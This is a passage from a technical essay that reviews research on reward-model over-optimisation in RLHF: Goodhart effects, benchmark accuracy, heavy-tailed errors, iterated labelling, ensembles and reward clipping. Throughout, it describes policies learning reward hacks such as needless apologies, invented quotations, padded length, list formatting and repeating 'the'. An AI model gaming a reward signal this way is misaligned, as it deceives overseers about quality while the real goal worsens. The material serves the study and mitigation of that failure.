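The jointly normal model predicts only the linear term. In that model, the optimal policy raises the target by $\rho\,\sigma_V\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,d$ for a gold score with a standard deviation of 1. So $a$ would be about 1.4 times the correlation, $b$ would be zero, and the target would never start to fall.

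Gao and colleagues use similar reasoning to assign their coefficients to the two Goodhart effects. They prove that if the target is normally distributed and the error is independent of it, the expected target is linear in the proxy, exactly when the error is also normal and approximately when it is confined to a very small range. Under these conditions, regressional Goodhart alone would let the target keep rising with the proxy. Since the gold score fell, either the error has some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall and of the coefficient $b$. As an example, they suppose that longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. The proxy's own score is roughly linear in $d$, and they attribute the gap between its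 slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart.

This division makes sense for best-of-n, where $a$ is the slope at the start. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, where $a$ is the gain per unit of distance at $d=1$ and so depends on the unit. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes every distance 1.2 times larger and moves part of $b$ into $a$, but a real difference between two kinds of failure could not depend on the choice of unit.

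### Do better reward models over-optimise less?

As the proxies grew, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, so all of the improvement came from the fall in $b$.

Under best-of-n, halving $b$ while $a$ stays the same doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. A gold score that peaked at 3 nats, or about 54 draws, would then peak at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws.

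More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on test data would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their results weakly support this. If it were true in general, developers would only need to lower the average error. But these proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model's labels on the same policy's answers. Under such uniform conditions, a reward model that does better on ordinary answers will probably do better on unusual ones too. *Reward Model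 Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold reward model, similarly reports that over-optimisation diminished over successive rounds of training as the reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement began to level off after three rounds.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from it, but did not over-optimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

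At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty reached higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no higher, so the extra proxy score was all error. The penalty kept the policy closer to where it started, but stopping training earlier would have had the same effect on the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result is consistent with the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which every well-tuned penalty prevented a collapse, because early stopping can also prevent one.

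Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

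### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the answer people preferred higher than the other. Two studies cast doubt on this practice. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones, as judged by separate high-accuracy models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found, in a synthetic setting, a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the performance of the optimised policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave quite differently under optimisation. That paper's slides suggest that Goodhart effects other than the regressional one may be involved, as one would expect if accuracy mostly measures ordinary noise.

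Larger comparisons since then show that the answer depends on how developers use the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which most questions require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each for best-of-16 on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores and average task results had a correlation of 0.87.

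Best-of-16 is weak optimisation. Its KL divergence is only 1.8 nats, and the policy might easily have given the selected answer anyway. The regressional effect probably dominates at this level, and in the jointly normal model the gain is then proportional to the correlation. A benchmark that measures ordinary accuracy should predict such results well.

Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The worst reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same performance, close to the 60.3 achieved by training directly on the preference data.

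Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These models came from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and reinforcement learning results poorly.

However, their figures come from the best checkpoint in each set of runs, so they compare only the peaks of the curves. These results cannot show whether a more accurate reward model delayed the decline after the peak.

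### Accuracy on whose answers?

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still train a policy badly. They too used a strong reward model as the target. They trained five proxies on preference data, varying only the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy they were about to train. The remaining answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth proxy by moving the target's scores closer together without changing their order.

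The table gives each proxy's accuracy on both kinds of answers and its reward variance, which measures how much its scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to give to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues first put all the scores on a common scale.

| Proxy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
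| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Target with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The five trained proxies rank in almost opposite order on UltraFeedback and on the policy's own answers, and the one that is most accurate on UltraFeedback is the worst on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that such proxies trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, their term for gains in the proxy that do not carry over to the target. A benchmark measures how close a proxy is to the target on the benchmark's answers, not on the reference policy's.

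Their main result is a proof that training is slow when reward variance is low, because the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy produces. The minimum time needed to raise the target by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance eight times smaller doubles this minimum. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in the target was 0.83 across the six proxies. The correlation with the gain was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback.

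These negative correlations are not a good reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. They come from only six proxies, one of which the researchers designed to be perfectly accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Among the five ordinary proxies in the table, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation above 0.99, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered.

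The variance result also concerns training speed, a separate problem from Goodhart's law. Best-of-n with the squeezed proxy would always pick the sampled answer with the highest target value, because squeezing leaves the order unchanged. In the first few passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the target faster than training on the target itself, but with longer training on a proxy, the target levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models typically reached a given target value at a lower KL divergence, as the normal model predicts for a higher correlation.

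In a separate experiment with four public reward models and several initial policies, the best reward model depended on the initial policy, so no single benchmark ranking could have been right for every policy.

### Benchmarks that predict better

Several recent papers propose tests that predict the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy does. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that trained the same initial policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

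*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with performance after reinforcement learning. A stricter score that also counts the quality of the reasoning correlated at 0.95. Part of this difference may be statistical, because the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a correlation shrinks when the values vary so little.

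*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark correlates significantly more strongly with results than others do, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In all three cases, the researchers were testing a measure they had proposed. The optimizer's curse applies to benchmarks too, because people are more likely to publish benchmarks that happened to predict well, and those will tend to do somewhat worse on new reward models.

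Better tests still seem likely to exist, since the proposed ones target errors that an average over easy comparisons would miss. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which check for a reward model's shortcomings, predict the trained policy's performance better than average scores do. This fits the theory, in which averaging hides the errors that matter under strong optimisation. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that better reasoning does not necessarily make an evaluator more robust to over-optimisation.

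### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

According to the theorems on independent error, a closer proxy cannot make severe selection work if the error has a much heavier tail than the target. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, which they also searched for exploitable texts.

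They began with 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Such sequences are gibberish, so they also had the chat model Llama 2 write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. The Llama texts are more relevant because the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy, which in practice doesn't produce gibberish.

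Kwa and colleagues judged the tails with Q–Q plots, which compare the ordered scores with the values expected from a given distribution. Scores from a normal distribution lie on a straight line in a normal plot. In an exponential plot, a tail lighter than exponential bends downwards, and a heavy tail gets steadily steeper.

They also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of $x/t$ over all scores $x$ above a cut-off $t$. As the cut-off rises, this average settles near $1/k$ if the tail is a power law with exponent $k$, and keeps falling if the tail is light.

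| Reward model | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama 2 | Approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail |

In the ambiguous case, the scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier in the exponential plot could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high cut-offs, which would mean a power law with an exponent of 5. But the estimate fluctuated, and Kwa and colleagues consider it consistent with a light tail. Their search for high-scoring texts also found nothing extreme.

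Kwa and colleagues tested only two reward models. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides no evidence about texts much rarer than one in 16,000, which reinforcement learning may be able to produce.

These measurements are of the proxy, whereas the theorems are about the error. This makes little difference if the error is independent of the target, because the proxy is the sum of the two and a heavy-tailed error makes that sum heavy-tailed. If they are dependent, the error can be heavy-tailed even when the proxy is not. For example, a disastrously bad text with an ordinary score has an enormous error, but the distribution of scores would not show it. Kwa and colleagues think that a heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed proxy is possible but unusual.

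To test how a heavy-tailed error would affect training, researchers constructed one. They used an ordinary reward model's score as the target and made a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a text contained the word "the". They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on the proxy, adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a fixed value. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy score passed a billion.

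The experiment shows that training can find the kind of policy that the KL theorems only prove to exist. But the researchers had made such a policy easy to find, since each additional "the" moved training a little closer to it. They also note that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented the result.

### Why does over-optimisation occur with light tails?

If reward models' errors are light-tailed, the fall in the target that Gao and colleagues observed still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and target. As alternatives, they suggest that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

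The data from Gao and colleagues are evidence against both alternatives, at least for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues report that the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $d$, and slightly more slowly under best-of-n. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, $d$ grows by 30%. Over the same range, the expected highest of $n$ draws grows by 32% for a normal distribution, but nearly quadruples for a power law with an exponent of 3. The proxy scores therefore looked light-tailed over the range in which the target fell. A heavy tail further out could not have caused the fall, because best-of-n never drew from it. This leaves dependence as the most likely explanation.

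*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of the kind of feature that could be responsible. Training inadvertently taught a reward model to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

A toy model shows how this can produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and that one in 1,000 of both the good and the bad answers contains a needless apology. An apology lowers an answer's value by 0.5 but raises its score by 1. The error never exceeds 1.5, so its tail is extremely light, and the correlation between proxy and target is 0.996.

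As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy first learns to give good answers, because they are common. At $\beta=0.25$, 98% of its answers are good, only 5% contain an apology, and the average target has risen from 0.50 to 0.96. At $\beta=0.1$, almost every answer is good, but 96% contain an apology, and the average target has fallen to 0.52 even though the proxy has kept rising.

Preventing this would require correcting the reward model's score for apologies, which are too rare in the original policy's answers for a small sample to reveal. Making its other scores more precise would not help. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for ways to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that answers with a high error are no worse than others, but they leave open how to do so.

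Over-optimisation can also happen without any fall in the overall target. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robot policies trained on a reward model that judges from images, and uses the simulator's state to measure what the robots actually did, independently of the reward. As training went on, the robots succeeded at their task more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common. The proxy would have seemed to be working if judged by the success rate alone. The usual evaluation of the reward model did not reveal the problem either, because it masked the model's errors on the cases that optimisation was making more frequent.

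## What kind of improvement to the proxy addresses extremal failures?

Labelling the original policy's answers would rarely show that a reward model overrates needless apologies, because only one answer in 1,000 contains such an apology. After optimisation at $\beta=0.1$, 96% of answers do, so labelling ten of the optimised policy's answers would be enough to expose the error.

More labels from the original policy make the proxy closer in the usual sense, by lowering its average error under that policy. Labels from the optimised policy lower its error on the answers that optimisation selects. In this example, the proxy's root mean squared error is 0.05 under the original policy and about 1.5 under the optimised one.

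The coverage bound and the regret bound of Hsu and colleagues both contain the root mean squared error on the labelled answers times the square root of the coverage coefficient. More labels from the same source reduce the error. Labels from the optimised policy reduce that policy's coverage coefficient to 1, because the policy is now the source of the labels.

### Labelling what the optimised policy produces

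Developers can repeat this in rounds. They optimise a policy, have people label its outputs, retrain the reward model on the labels and optimise again. But the coefficient is 1 only for the old policy. Optimising against the retrained reward model produces a new policy, which moves towards outputs that the model scores too highly.

Suppose that one answer in a million contains an invented quotation. Like an apology, an invented quotation raises the score by 1 and lowers the target value by 0.5, and no answer contains both. At $\beta=0.05$, 99.9% of the optimised policy's answers contain an apology and 0.1% contain an invented quotation, so a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no invented quotations. After the developer corrects the score for apologies, a second round of optimisation produces invented quotations in 99.8% of answers. The average target value is 0.50 after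 each round.

A KL penalty limits how long this can go on. At $\beta=0.05$, a flaw that adds 1 to the score can become at most 485 million times as common relative to ordinary answers. A flaw that starts in one in a trillion answers therefore stays below one in 2,000. With a weaker penalty, the developer would have to find and correct rarer flaws too.

The experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* give evidence of both the benefit and the limit. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions.

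In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, however the researchers combined the labels. In one version, they trained the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, and it did much better than in the first round with no more data. This suggests that the source of the labels mattered as well as their number, although this version used only four random seeds instead of the usual eight.

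Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. More data probably explains part of the advantage, but older labels also preserve earlier corrections. In the example, the second policy almost never apologises, so a reward model trained from scratch only on its answers would not learn that apologies are bad. If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from four policies, none of the four can have a coverage coefficient above 4.

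The researchers also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. The mismatch between them rose again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. We would expect this if each new policy moves beyond the labelled answers.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that the rounds will converge. The paper cites a theorem that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the example, correcting the score of one feature replaced nearly every answer.

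New labels also may not repair a policy that has already over-optimised. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round.

These experiments assume perfect labels, since the gold model defines the target, but human labelers can correct only the flaws they notice. Someone who reads a clinical note without the transcript can't tell an invented blood pressure from a real one, so they may reward the invented one.

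### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Fresh labels reveal an error only after a policy has begun to exploit it. An ensemble of reward models could give an earlier warning. If a developer trains several models on the same data with different random seeds, their scores should be similar on familiar answers and may differ on unfamiliar ones. The developer can then lower the reward for answers where the scores differ.

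Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with five reward models and a larger gold model. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

With best-of-12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Optimising the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score.

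Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models per task from each. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, but two from different pretraining runs selected different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time.

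On a summarisation task, an ensemble of reward models did better when its members were pretrained separately. Answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's answers 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not.

However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. An assistant trained with an ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length and copied more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The individual reward models all gave high scores to these habits because they had learned from the same preferences and extrapolated in the same wrong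 direction beyond the training data.

A different rule for combining the scores cannot solve this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. For $k$ reward models with scores $U_1,\dots,U_k$, it gives

$$\tilde U=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-U_i/\beta}\right).$$

The combined score approaches the mean of the reward models' scores for large $\beta$ and the lowest score for small $\beta$. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. If two reward models score an answer 0 and 1, the combined score is 0.49 at $\beta=10$, 0.38 at $\beta=1$ and 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$. If both models overrate an answer by 1, the combined score also overrates it by 1 at every $\beta$.

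Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Five judges who all wrongly like apologies produce the same scores as five accurate judges in a world where apologies are good. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or assumptions about how the judges err.

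Shared errors also limit what more judges can add. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,r\right).$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $r\sigma^2$ instead of zero. At $r=0.5$, no number of judges does better than two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

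They also let five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. A perfect selector would have reached 37%. Neither using the lowest score nor adding an uncertainty penalty did reliably better than averaging. But only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

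Outside evidence can also be hard to obtain. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of the ensembles as independent checks. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where no exact answer exists, a second reward model may therefore be a poor way to find errors that an ensemble's members share. Eisenstein and colleagues had a related problem, in that a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensembles detected less reward hacking than a judge that had not seen those data.

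Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). To save computation, some researchers build an ensemble by training only small output layers or adapters on top of one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the members of such an ensemble will share more errors than separately pretrained models would.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also tested ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the results of retraining on all the labels. Ensembles may therefore be more useful when each member is already fairly good, though two sizes are not much evidence for a trend.

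### Clipping and reshaping the reward

A developer can also cap the enormous scores that heavy-tailed errors produce. For the normal target with power-law error and a correlation of 0.9999996, the optimal policy under a KL limit of 10 nats gains 0.04 standard deviations. Counting every score above 5 as 5 raises that gain to about 4.4, almost as much as a perfect proxy would give.

With clipping, the size of the error matters again. When errors are a thousand times larger and the correlation is 0.76, the gain with the same limit is only 0.77 standard deviations. That is far better than the 0.00004 without clipping, but many mediocre outcomes reach the maximum score through error. About 1.1% of the reference policy's outcomes score 5 or more, so a policy can reach the maximum with 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and further divergence can't raise its score. If it reaches the maximum with as little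 divergence as possible, it picks at random among those outcomes, as a quantilizer would.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a smoother limit. For an answer $x$ and $M$ reference answers $x_1,\dots,x_M$ to the same prompt, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x)-U(x_m))}}.$$

Under the usual model of preference data, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $x$ to that reference answer. The researchers chose this S-shaped function after empirical evaluation. It is steepest where the two answers score the same and levels off gradually, which they consider suitable for stable training. Against a single reference answer, a lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Even a lead of a billion would add less than 0.007 more, so a policy would gain almost nothing from making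 its exploits more extreme.

Neither method corrects the order of the answers, so an answer with an apology still scores higher than the same answer without one. Reshaping therefore helps with errors that matter because of their size, but it does not correct the reward model's ranking where it is wrong.

A limit can also create an error if the target is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are the real goal and are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the agent's rewards removes its incentive to account for the size of its largest gains and losses. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the others, while another earns 0.5 every day. The first strategy loses about 9 a day on average, but if the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, it averages 0.98 and the safe strategy averages 0.5.

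Kwa and colleagues think reshaping can be harmless, for instance when the reward isn't the intended goal anyway. They mention Atari games, where researchers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. A developer who sets a limit generally needs some idea of how valuable a real success can be. If the limit is below that level, the best outcomes score the same as lesser ones, and if it is far above, large errors can still get through.

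### Combining several proxies

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal might be key to alleviating Goodhart's law, partly because averaging reduces variance. But averaging the typists' entries left the tail exponent unchanged. To see why, suppose $k$ proxies have independent errors, each of which exceeds a large value $x$ with probability $Cx^{-a}$. Power-law errors are subexponential, so the chance that the sum of $k$ errors exceeds a high level is about $k$ times the chance for one. The average exceeds $x$ when the sum exceeds $kx$, which gives

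$$\Pr(\bar X>x)=\Pr(X_1+\dots+X_k>kx)\approx k\,C(kx)^{-a}=k^{1-a}\,Cx^{-a}.$$

Averaging leaves the exponent at $a$ and changes only the constant in front. With $a=3$, averaging five proxies makes large errors 25 times rarer, which is equivalent to dividing one proxy's errors by about 2.9. The limit in Theorem 5 stays the same. If the errors were normally distributed, averaging five proxies would make an error of five standard deviations about $10^{22}$ times rarer. If $a$ is below 1, averaging makes large errors more common.

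The median does raise the exponent, as it did for the typists, and the lowest score raises it further. If each of five proxies overrates an outcome by some large amount one time in a million, the median does so about one time in $10^{17}$, and the lowest score, which requires all five to err together, one time in $10^{30}$. But using the lowest score means that a single proxy can cause an excellent outcome to be rejected by badly underrating it.

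These figures depend almost entirely on the proxies' errors being independent. If one error in a thousand affects all five proxies at once, the median and the lowest score both overrate an outcome about one time in a billion. That is still less often than the mean does, but far more often than one time in $10^{17}$ or $10^{30}$.

A developer should therefore look for proxies that fail in different places. A sprint test would have protected the scout against Wadlow, but arm span did not, because the disease that made him tall probably lengthened his arms too. Afrin and Shihab give similar advice about outside measures of quality. They trust an exact verifier and a separate judge more than two closely related language models.

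The table compares the remedies. The two noise columns apply when the error is independent of the target, and the last column covers outcomes that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

| Remedy | Light-tailed noise | Heavy-tailed noise | Unvisited regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels on the reference policy's outputs | Raises the correlation, and the gain with it | Delays the decline but leaves the limit unchanged | Little help, because the labels rarely cover them |
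| Fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs | Helps by adding data | Corrects errors that recur in similar outputs, but not isolated accidents | Helps most, but needs repeating as the policy moves |
| Averaging several proxies | Helps, down to the error they share | Makes large errors rarer but keeps the exponent | Helps only if the proxies err differently there |
| Median or lowest score of several proxies | Helps, down to the error they share | Raises the exponent if the proxies' errors are independent | Helps only if the proxies err differently there |
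| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble | Little help beyond averaging if the noise is equal everywhere | Helps if the members disagree about extreme scores | Fails where all members extrapolate alike |
| Clipping or reshaping the reward | No help, and a low limit discards information | Removes the reward for extreme errors, but misstates a heavy-tailed target | Limits the size of the overestimate but leaves the wrong ranking |
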